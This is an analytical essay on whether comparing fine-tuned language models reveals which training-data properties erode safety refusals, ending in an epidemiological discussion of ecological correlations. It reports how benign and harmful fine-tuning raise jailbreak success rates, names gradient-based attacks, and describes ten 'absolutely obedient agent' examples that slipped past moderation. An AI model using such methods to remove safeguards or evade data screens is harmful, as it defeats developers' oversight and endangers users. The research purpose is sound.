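# Can comparisons across fine-tuned models show which training data properties weaken safety?

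## Fine-tuning, attack success rates and causal claims

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, for example to answer legal questions or write in a house style. A fine-tuned model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Some datasets have this effect far more than others, and researchers want to know which properties of the data are responsible. One method is to fine-tune the same model on several datasets, measure how often attacks succeed against each resulting model, and look for dataset properties that correlate with the success rates. Whether this method can identify causes is partly a statistical question.

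### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model computes, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers that govern this computation are the model's weights, and even a small chat model has billions of them. A fine-tuning dataset usually consists of prompts, each with a desired response. Training moves the weights in small steps so that the desired responses become more probable. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

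−Σᵢ log p(responseᵢ | promptᵢ ; θ),

where the sum runs over the examples in the dataset. The sum has no term for prompts outside the dataset. If the changes that help a model imitate customer-service emails also make it readier to explain how to steal a car, nothing in the objective pushes back.

Every run also has a training recipe, which sets the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples each step uses), the number of steps, and the rule for stopping.

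Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method shrank the file that stores one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such reductions let a university group train dozens of variants of one model and compare them.

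### Refusals, and how harmless data weaken them

Before releasing chat models, developers train them to recognise and refuse harmful requests. The usual methods are forms of fine-tuning, as *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) explains. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences among the model's answers to steer training. Because training produces this refusal behaviour, further training can remove it.

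*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident. The researchers tested Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions, which they wrote in 11 categories drawn from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers reported the share that scored 5. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama-2. Harmful data had a much larger effect. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples of compliance with harmful instructions raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

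The effect persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. Of these, 84 complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points above the original model's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses when asked how to rob a bank. After 200 steps of training on Alpaca it begins to lay out a plan, but after 200 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses.

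The contrast holds beyond that one request. When fine-tuned with LoRA on any of three general instruction datasets, this model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests, compared with at most 1.4% after training on mathematics or medical exam questions. The starting model and training recipe were the same throughout, so the choice of dataset as a whole caused these differences in safety. It is still unclear which of the many properties that distinguish Alpaca from GSM8K is responsible.

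### How an attack success rate comes about

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Measuring it requires a fixed list of requests, an attack, and a judge. HarmBench, a test collection by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. An attack alters each request to get around the refusal, for instance by appending a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. The model answers the altered request, and a judge, usually another language model, marks the answer 1 if it exhibits the harmful behaviour and 0 otherwise. The ASR is the average of these marks as a percentage.

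Without an attack, the same procedure measures the rate of harmful compliance, which is the share of plainly asked harmful requests that the model helps with. For example, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave each of their models 440 unsafe instructions and had a judge model decide which ones the tested model fulfilled. The two measures can differ because a model may refuse every plain request but still comply when an attacker adds a clever suffix.

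An ASR depends on the procedure as well as on the model. If an attack may try repeatedly and one success is enough, a request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed about 98% of the time in 392 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the judge can also create differences by itself. Let α be the true rate of success, TPR the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected ASR is then

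TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

If attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly, the measured attack success rates (ASRs) can still differ. If the judge counts 90% of the successful attacks on the first model as successes, but also 30% of the failed ones, the measured ASR is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured ASR is 46%, which is 14 points lower even though the models are equally safe. Fine-tuning changes the length and style of a model's answers, which might change a judge's errors.

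### Rank correlation and the p-value

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model on four datasets and gets the following hypothetical results. Mean response length is a dataset-level feature, one number that describes a whole dataset.

| Dataset | Mean response length (words) | Rank | ASR | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| C | 120 | 3 | 21% | 2 |
| D | 400 | 4 | 60% | 4 |

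Spearman rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (identical). When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and n is the number of datasets. Here the differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because the formula uses ranks only, it ignores the fact that A, B and C lie within two points of each other while D stands 38 points above them. An ASR of 23% for D would give the same 0.8.

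The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the feature and the outcome were unrelated. Four datasets can be ranked in 24 orders. If all are equally likely, 8 of them give a ρ of 0.8 or more in either direction, so p = 8/24, or about 0.33. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Four datasets can't produce a p-value that low, since even perfect agreement gives 2/24, or about 0.08. With more datasets, a small p-value becomes possible. It would make coincidence a poor explanation of the pattern, but it wouldn't rule out any other explanation.

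### Three claims

From a correlation between response length and ASR a reader might take any of the following:

1. Prediction: a model fine-tuned on a dataset with long responses is more likely to be vulnerable.
2. Intervention: lengthening the responses in a given dataset would make the resulting model more vulnerable.
3. Removal: deleting the examples with long responses would make the resulting model safer.

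The three are easy to confuse. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, the six-dataset study discussed in later sections, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) ask which features increase vulnerability. They offer their findings as a guide to filtering and propose to test whether screening datasets can predict vulnerability.

The first claim can be true while the second is false. Suppose that dataset D in the table consists of detailed answers to criminal requests. The responses are long because they contain detailed instructions, and the model becomes vulnerable because it has learned to give such instructions. Response length would then help predict vulnerability among datasets of this kind, but padding the answers in dataset A would not make a model trained on it more vulnerable.

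The second claim can also be true while the third is false, as the results of Qi and colleagues show. Harmful content clearly caused the damage in their experiments. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 91.8% after training on 100 harmful examples and 88.8% after training on 10, so a filter that caught nine in ten of them would have lowered the rate by only three percentage points. In Llama-2, the same reduction in examples made a larger difference, with rates of 80.0% and 50.0%. Deleting examples also makes the dataset smaller, changes its mix of topics and, if the number of passes is fixed, shortens the training.

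The first claim also doesn't fully support the third. The correlation is based on averages over whole datasets, while a filter acts on single examples. Inferring the effects of single examples from dataset averages risks the ecological fallacy.

### What a causal effect is

The second claim is a causal one, and for fine-tuning it has an unusually clear meaning. Take a dataset D and make a copy D′ that differs from it in one property only, such as the length of the responses. Train the same starting model on each with the same recipe and test both in the same way. The causal effect of the change is

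ASR after training on D′ − ASR after training on D.

Researchers can fine-tune the same model both with and without a change to the training data. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so randomised trials compare groups that, apart from the drug, differ only by luck. A single pair of fine-tuning runs is still not enough, because training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, which is controlled by a starting number called the random seed. Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on Dolly several times, changing only the seed, and in the most extreme case the share of requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. The effect of a data change is therefore an average over many runs, and a difference of a few points between two single runs may be noise.

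Changing one property of the training data without changing others is hard. Fraser and colleagues came fairly close in another experiment. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers, which came from humans or other external sources, with answers from the model they were about to train. Harmfulness rose much less, which is good evidence that the answers matter. But the new answers presumably differed from the old in length, vocabulary, tone and accuracy, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the effect.

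A comparison of ready-made datasets is further still from the definition. Nobody assigned response length to the datasets by chance; it came along with the subject, the authors and the purpose of each collection. Any of these may be a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so creates an association between them. A causal diagram makes the problem visible. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the invented dataset D the diagram is

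response length ← harmful content → attack success rate.

The diagram has no arrow from length to ASR, but the two will still correlate because both depend on harmful content. A researcher who believes that length directly affects ASR would add that arrow. Both diagrams imply a positive correlation, so observing that correlation does not show which diagram is correct.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this distinction with a "do" operator. E[ASR | length = 400] is the average ASR among models whose training data happened to have 400-word responses. E[ASR | do(length = 400)] would be the average if someone set the length to 400 and left the confounders as they were. Comparing datasets estimates the first quantity. It estimates the second only if there are no confounders or the analysis adjusts for all of them. That adjustment requires datasets in which length and harmful content vary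 separately.

### Who needs the answer

People who assemble or filter fine-tuning data need the second and third claims because they decide what to rewrite or discard, and a warning sign alone is no reason to do either. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can be in this position, with no provider to check the result.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks that Microsoft runs when it trains a model on a customer's data. The first screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training, and stops the job if it finds too much. The second tests the finished model and blocks its deployment if it produces harmful content too often. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, even existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs after January 6, 2027. Microsoft, however, extended training of GPT-4o for its current customers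 in February 2026.

The first claim is enough for deciding which datasets deserve a closer look before training, and providers have reason to want better signs than toxic content. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to be an "absolutely obedient agent". No moderation tool they tried flagged any of the ten, yet fine-tuning on them raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3%. But a provider soon needs to know whether a property causes the loss of safety as well as predicting it. Microsoft's message to a customer whose data fail the screen ends "Please fix the data and try again", and that advice is sound only if fixing the flagged property makes the model safer. If a screen relied on response length, customers would have a reason to shorten their responses. If length were only correlated with the real cause, the shortened datasets would pass but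 the models would be as vulnerable as before.

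## The case for comparing datasets

A company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own data needs to know, preferably before training, whether data of that kind tend to make models less safe. Comparing models already fine-tuned on different datasets is a way to answer this without waiting for a full theory of why fine-tuning weakens refusals.

### What the method offers

In *Accidental Misalignment*, the first version of the six-dataset study, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work had shown that both harmless and harmful data can erode safeguards, but had mostly examined individual training examples or particular attacks. Few researchers had asked which features of a whole dataset matter. Yet people usually choose between whole datasets. A developer who downloads a legal dataset from a public repository rarely reads its examples one by one.

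The method also lets a researcher test thirteen features almost as easily as one, because most of the work lies in training the models and attacking them. After that, each additional feature takes one new number per dataset and no further training. A controlled experiment, by contrast, needs a new version of the data and new training runs for every property it tests. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, call experiments that vary one thing at a time rigorous but "costly in compute and development time", and they ask whether existing models could provide some of the same knowledge.

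Another advantage of existing datasets is that people actually train on them. Pandey and colleagues chose theirs for practical relevance and public availability. They included cybersecurity data, for example, because companies often fine-tune models for security work. A dataset edited to isolate one property may not resemble any that people would use.

Finally, comparison lets researchers test many data properties, which is useful when theory predicts their effects poorly. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of a single trait, such as cooperation, and measured how other traits changed. They repeated this for 24 traits. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the changes from a description of the experiment, and its best forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the measurements.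 Forecasts based on known correlations between human personality traits reached 0.32. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. A researcher who tested only the properties that looked dangerous in advance would probably have left cooperation out.

A screening tool would need results that carry over from one model to another, and there is some evidence that they do. In the same experiments, the best guide to how fine-tuning would change a model was how the same fine-tuning had changed the other two models (ρ = 0.71). *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes another regularity. It concerns models trained to show a persona on one kind of prompt, and compares how often the persona appears on that kind (p_in) with how often it appears on other kinds (p_out). Across models and training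 settings, the two rates often follow a straight line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(p_in) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. So the side effects of fine-tuning are at least partly orderly. Both methods of prediction, however, use measurements from models that have already had the training in question. A screen that reads only the text of a new dataset has less to work with, and even with their better information Hunter and colleagues conclude that "generalization remains hard to predict".

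### The six-dataset study

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six question-and-answer datasets. Alpaca was the harmless baseline. Three others covered electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The remaining two, LAT Harmful and CB Harmful, come from research on defending models and contain answers that comply with harmful requests. One prompt in LAT Harmful is a request for a manual for stealing a car, and the response begins with instructions.

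All six runs used LoRA at rank 16, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 2. Training stopped when the loss, the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, reached 1.3. The loss is averaged per token here, so at 1.3 the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.27 on (geometric) average. The researchers found this threshold by trial and error. They used it because models that fit their data equally well should differ due to the data rather than how long they trained.

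They then attacked each model with three methods from HarmBench: Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), AutoPrompt and PEZ. All three search for wording that gets the model to comply, using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output. The test set had 80 requests: 21 about copyrighted text, 17 about manipulation, 16 about cybercrime, 14 about other crimes and 12 about drugs and dangerous chemicals. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers.

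| Training data | Examples | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 13.8% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 1,131 | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Legal | 500 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 21.7% |
| LAT Harmful | 4,948 | 35.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
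| CB Harmful | 4,994 | 56.3% | 70.0% | 58.8% | 61.7% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) rose after training on each of the six datasets. The two harmful datasets raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points, and the four harmless ones by 1.2 to 2.9 points. With 80 requests, one extra success adds 1.25 points to an ASR, so the harmless datasets added between zero and four successes per attack.

The harmful datasets weakened some refusals more than others. Training on CB Harmful raised the success rate of PEZ attacks from 0% to 64.3% for requests about crime and from 17.6% to 88.2% for requests about manipulation, but the rate for copyright stayed at 14.3%.

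Two further checks support the view that the training weakened safeguards in particular. General ability hardly changed, with the original model scoring 68.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the lowest-scoring fine-tuned model 66.5%. Tests for changes in toxicity, honesty, gender bias and similar traits also showed little amplification of bad behaviour.

In the first version, Pandey and colleagues repeated the PEZ attack on two other models. CB Harmful raised the ASR of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 23.0% to 54.0% and that of Falcon 7B Instruct from 21.3% to 52.5%. None of the four harmless datasets changed either model's ASR by more than 1.2 points, and they ranked differently on each model, with Alpaca having the largest effect on Qwen and cybersecurity the largest on Falcon. The harmful datasets therefore damage other models too, but these runs give little reason to think that the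 ranking of the harmless datasets holds across models.

### Thirteen features

To find out what distinguishes the more damaging datasets, the researchers calculated thirteen features. Ten of them are five measures applied separately to prompts and to responses:

- length, in tokens
- type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which is a rough measure of how varied the vocabulary is
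- readability, from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence length and word complexity
- sentiment, from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive)
- toxicity, as scored by a classifier

The other three compare each prompt with its response. An embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are three ways to measure how close the two lists are.

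Pandey and colleagues averaged each feature over a dataset's examples to get one value per dataset. Mean response length, for instance, ranges from 45.5 tokens in the legal data to 374 in CB Harmful. They then calculated the Spearman correlation of each feature with the ASR.

| Feature | Correlation with ASR | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Response length** | 0.714 | 0.0009 |
| **Prompt toxicity** | 0.708 | 0.0010 |
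| **Response toxicity** | 0.701 | 0.0012 |
| **Prompt TTR** | 0.613 | 0.0068 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.038 | 0.88 |
| Response sentiment | −0.038 | 0.88 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.038 | 0.88 |
| Prompt length | −0.246 | 0.32 |
| Prompt readability | −0.303 | 0.22 |
| Response readability | −0.401 | 0.099 |
| KL divergence | −0.414 | 0.088 |
| **Prompt sentiment** | −0.664 | 0.0027 |
| **Response TTR** | −0.714 | 0.0009 |

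The six features in bold are reported as significant, although several of the p-values are smaller than six independent datasets could produce even with perfect agreement. Taken at face value, the table shows an association between vulnerability and long responses with a repetitive vocabulary, and between vulnerability and prompts that are toxic, negative in tone and varied in vocabulary.

Negative correlations are easy to misread, and Pandey and colleagues misread them in the first version of their study. Response TTR had a correlation of −0.714 with attack success, so datasets with more varied responses went with lower attack success, but they wrote that repetitive responses may preserve alignment. They made the same mistake with prompt sentiment, where the correlation of −0.664 links more positive prompts to safer models, but they credited negative prompts. They also reversed the direction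 of the correlation for KL divergence, which was not significant. In the published version, they write that varied vocabulary in responses may make models more robust, which agrees with the table. Anyone who had filtered data based on the first version would have kept the repetitive responses and discarded the varied ones.

No prior theory contradicted the wrong reading of response TTR, which helps explain why it seemed plausible enough to print. The researchers call the study exploratory and explain that they included common measures even where nobody had worked out a connection with robustness, hoping that patterns would emerge and suggest hypotheses. In the first version, they also describe their findings as preliminary and warn of possible confounding. In the published version, they make the stronger claim that the work links dataset characteristics "causally" to robustness. To support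 a causal reading, they removed selected examples and retrained in the first version, and added a mediation analysis in the published one.

### Precedents from pretraining

Before fine-tuning, a language model goes through pretraining, a much longer phase in which it learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Training new models to compare pretraining data sources can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers have good reason to compare existing ones instead. In at least two cases, they then ran experiments to test what the comparisons suggested.

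Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, wanted to know which websites make good training material. They took 90 public models and 9,841 web domains. For each pair they measured the model's loss on pages from the domain, that is, how badly the model predicts them. (Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity.) They also recorded each model's error rate on a benchmark. If models that predict a domain well also tend to do well on the benchmark, the domain gets a high score:

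γⱼ = Σ sign(yₖ − yₗ) · (rankⱼ(xₖ) − rankⱼ(xₗ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of models k and l, y is a model's benchmark error, and rankⱼ(x) is the rank of its loss on domain j. The procedure then takes domains in order of their score until it has enough text. In the main version, a simple classifier learns to tell the chosen pages from the rest, so that it can filter other pages too.

A high score is a correlation between models' loss on a domain and their benchmark error. Thrush and colleagues saw that this alone does not justify choosing data, because it doesn't show how adding pages from that domain would change the loss. They couldn't learn this from the public models either, since the developers of many of them had not disclosed the training data. Instead, they relied on the fact that training on a text lowers the loss on similar texts. They also assumed that benchmark error rises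 with a weighted sum of the losses on the different domains. If a developer samples domains in proportion to those weights, pretraining directly minimises the sum that the error depends on.

They then tested the conclusion by training new models. At 160 million parameters, they compared seven ways of choosing data on eight benchmarks. Their method had an average rank of 1.75, against 3.75 for no selection. Only a hand-built filter did better, at 1.375, and it needed a person to match the language of the data to each benchmark. For larger models, they published their plan before training anything, which committed them to reporting failures. On raw web data, the method beat the alternatives in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on data that others had already filtered heavily. The correlations were an early sign of this, since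 in the filtered data they all lay between 0.23 and 0.33 and so gave little basis for preferring one domain to another.

Liu and colleagues studied a question closer to that of the six-dataset study, namely how models' abilities relate to the composition of their training data. They collected data on 92 openly available models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, including each model's architecture and the proportions of web text, code, books and other sources in its training data. Where developers had not published the proportions, the researchers estimated them by classifying text that the model generated freely. They then fitted decision trees to predict benchmark scores from these properties and tested the predictions on held-out models.

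The baseline was a predictor that used only each model's size and the amount of its training text. Adding the other properties reduced the prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The analysis also suggested that training data with 15% to 25% code may give the best balance between programming and language tasks, and that more web text may make models less truthful.

To check both, Liu and colleagues trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results largely agreed with the predictions, but on one of the two truthfulness measures, the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. Even after these runs, they call their analysis observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They present comparison as a way to find hypotheses worth testing in controlled experiments, which is also the most defensible description of the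 six-dataset study.

### Precedents from fine-tuning

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design to the six-dataset study, but much larger. The researchers trained 1,070 models from 12 starting models and 10 datasets, including Alpaca. In the main comparison, they drew 1,000 examples from each dataset so that dataset size could not explain the differences. They measured abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but did not test safety.

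The training data's perplexity under the starting model best predicted improvement. Data with low perplexity, which the model could already predict well, helped most. The mean length of the examples correlated only modestly with improvement. This doesn't contradict the strong result for response length in the six-dataset study, which measured a different outcome, but it gives no independent support for length as an important feature. Harada and colleagues also found that the effects of particular datasets varied considerably between models, so results from a single model may not generalise. They did not test the perplexity result by changing a dataset's perplexity and retraining the models. They had over a thousand models but only ten datasets, so any claim about datasets in general still depends on ten cases.

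Other researchers take their features from inside the model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to behaviours. For example, activations lie further along one direction when the model is about to comply with a request than when it is about to refuse. If h is a list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the projection h · v measures how far the text lies along that direction. Researchers can use these projections to estimate, before training, which way a dataset would shift the model's behaviour.

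*DataShield* (2026) applies this idea to harmless fine-tuning data. It scores each example by how far it shifts the model's activations along a "compliance direction". To test the score, *DataShield* fine-tunes models on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and, separately, on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, then measures attack success on three collections of harmful requests. Models trained on the lowest-scoring examples were even safer than the original models. With dataset size held equal, the experiment confirmed that the score identifies data that affect safety. The experiment doesn't show which property of those examples matters, because high- and low-scoring examples may also differ in length, topic or style.

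### What six datasets lack

The six-dataset study has one advantage over the work on pretraining, which is that its main comparison uses a single starting model and a single training recipe. The public models that Thrush and Liu studied differ in size, architecture, age and much else, and any of those differences could confound a correlation between data and ability.

In other respects the precedents are much stronger. They compare 90 and 92 models, whereas Pandey and colleagues compare six datasets. Each of those models is either a separate combination of design and data or a stage in training one. The number of features is not itself the problem. Thrush and colleagues had more than a hundred times as many features as models, a far higher ratio than thirteen features for six datasets. But they used thousands of scores together to choose a body of text, rather than interpreting each feature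 separately, so errors in individual scores could partly cancel out. They also judged the method by the models it produced. The six-dataset study interprets each of six correlations separately, so an error in any of them directly affects the advice about filtering.

The work on pretraining also compares its predictions with those of a simple rule. Thrush and colleagues could explain between 78% and 93% of the variation in the benchmark rankings of held-out models, but a model's average loss over all domains explained between 75% and 92%. Most of the predictive power came from general quality, and only a little from knowing which domains mattered. For the six datasets, the obvious simple rule is to check whether the data contain compliant answers to harmful requests. That rule alone separates the two datasets with an ASR above 40% from the four below 22%. Pandey and colleagues do not report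 whether response length, vocabulary or any other feature improves on it, or how well their features predict the ASR for a dataset left out of the analysis.

The precedents differ most in how they move from a correlation to advice. Thrush and colleagues argued that selecting high-scoring text should change the outcome, then trained models on the selected text. Liu and colleagues varied the proportions of code and web text directly. The equivalent for response length would be to explain how longer answers could weaken refusals, then train models on longer and shorter versions of the same answers.

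## What epidemiology learned from comparing groups

Epidemiologists often have figures for whole groups but not for the people in them. They may know how much fat a country's average citizen eats and how many of its women die of breast cancer, but not what the women who died ate. They call a comparison of such groups an ecological study. Comparing fine-tuned models is similar, because each dataset contributes one average and one attack success rate (ASR). Epidemiologists have spent decades working out when the results of ecological studies also hold for individuals.

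### Literacy and birthplace

The best-known warning came from the sociologist Robinson in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Using the 1930 US census, Robinson calculated the same correlations for 97 million individuals aged ten and over, for the 48 states, and for the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau groups them.

| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
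|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the United States (9.9% against 3.1%), yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This was because immigrants mostly lived in parts of the country where the native-born were unusually literate. Someone who had only the state percentages could have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives.

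The percentages are misleading because they don't show how many people had both properties. New England had 6.7 million inhabitants aged ten and over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 illiterate. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black New Englanders from zero to 76,000. The true number was about 4,000, which could not have been found by comparing regional totals.

For race, the correlations have the same sign at every level, but the one for divisions is more than four times the one for individuals. Robinson noted that group correlations are usually larger than individual ones and tend to grow as small areas merge into big ones. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, which would otherwise weaken the correlation. So a correlation of 0.7 between a dataset's mean response length and the ASR doesn't show how strong the relation is among single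 examples.

### Splitting a correlation in two

A short derivation shows how the levels can disagree. Let xᵢⱼ be the value of some feature for individual i in group j, x̄ⱼ the mean of that group, and x̄ the mean of everyone. Each individual's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

xᵢⱼ − x̄ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + (x̄ⱼ − x̄).

Write the outcome y in the same way, multiply the two expressions, and average over all individuals. This gives four products. Two of them multiply a within-group distance by a between-group distance, and these average to zero, because the distances from a group's own mean cancel out inside that group. What remains is

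total covariance = covariance within groups + covariance between group means,

where larger groups count for more in both terms. Dividing by the standard deviations of x and y turns covariances into correlations and gives a rearranged version of Robinson's equation:

r = ηₓ η_y · r_between + √(1 − ηₓ²) · √(1 − η_y²) · r_within.

Here ηₓ² is the share of the variance in x that lies between groups, and η_y² is the same share for y. In this equation, r_between can take any value from −1 to 1 whatever the value of r_within, and vice versa.

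Suppose for now that each training example weakens a model's safeguards by a measurable amount, and consider three invented datasets of three examples each.

| Dataset | Response lengths (hundreds of words) | Harm of each example | Mean length | Mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 8 |

The dataset means lie on a rising line, so r_between is 1. Within each dataset, longer responses do less harm, so r_within is −1. The covariance is 6 between the dataset means and −2/3 within the datasets, for a total of 5⅓. Nine tenths of the variance in each variable lies between datasets, so the overall correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

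Someone choosing among the three datasets should take A, and comparing mean lengths leads to that choice. But a company usually has only its own dataset. If the owner of dataset C deletes the longest response, the mean length falls from 8 to 7.5 while the mean harm rises from 8 to 8.5. Only the relation between length and harm within the dataset matters to that owner, and a table of dataset averages contains no information about it.

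### Dietary fat and breast cancer

The most expensive attempt to settle such a question concerned diet. Boyd, Cousins and colleagues (1990) reported in *The feasibility of testing experimentally the dietary fat-breast cancer hypothesis* that breast cancer was about seven times as common in northern Europe and North America as in Asia. Genes could hardly explain the gap, since rates among Japanese migrants to the United States had risen to roughly those of white Americans. In 1975, Bruce Armstrong and Richard Doll had compared diets and cancer rates across countries and found that breast cancer was more common in countries where people ate more fat.

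*A meta-analysis of studies of dietary fat and breast cancer risk* puts the correlation between countries' fat consumption and breast cancer at 0.8 to 0.9, and adds that neither total calories nor any other part of the diet could account for it. Critics objected that the fat figures came from national food supplies and not from what people ate, but the supply figures agreed well with dietary surveys of individuals. Two other findings were harder to dismiss. A comparison of areas within China found no association between fat and deaths from breast cancer. And women in low-risk countries generally began menstruating later, reached menopause earlier and weighed less after it, all of which lower the risk. But nutrition affects all three, so they might be either rival explanations or the way diet affects risk.

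Researchers then studied individual women. A case-control study compares the past diets of women with and without breast cancer, whereas a cohort study records the diets of healthy women and tracks who develops it. *Low-Fat Dietary Pattern and Risk of Invasive Breast Cancer* (Prentice, Caan and colleagues, 2006) describes how the two designs gave different results. In a combined analysis of 12 case-control studies, women in the top fifth of fat intake had 1.46 times the risk of those in the bottom fifth. In an analysis of seven cohorts, the figure was 1.05, with no steady trend across the levels of intake. Case-control studies are open to recall bias, since a diagnosis may change how a woman remembers her diet.

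Boyd, Stone and colleagues (2003) pooled both kinds of study in *Dietary fat and breast cancer risk revisited* and found a relative risk of 1.13 for the highest fat intake against the lowest, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.03 to 1.25. The cohorts alone gave 1.11, with an interval that just included no effect. These effects are much smaller than a correlation of 0.9 might suggest, but they don't prove the hypothesis wrong, because diets differ less within one country than between countries and questionnaires record them poorly. One study that Prentice and colleagues cite found the association only when women kept food diaries.

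By then the Women's Health Initiative had begun a randomised trial to test the idea directly. It enrolled 48,835 women aged 50 to 79 who got at least 32% of their energy from fat. The trial randomly assigned 19,541 of them to group sessions aimed at cutting fat to 20% of energy, while the other 29,294 kept their usual diet. The planners assumed that a woman who got 20% of her energy from fat throughout life would have half the risk of one who got 40%. They expected women who changed their diet late to get only part of that benefit, so they predicted 14% fewer cancers in the low-fat group.

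Over an average of 8.1 years, 655 women in the low-fat group (0.42% a year) and 1,072 in the other group (0.45% a year) developed invasive breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares the two rates over time, was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.01. The data thus fit anything from a 17% reduction to no reduction.

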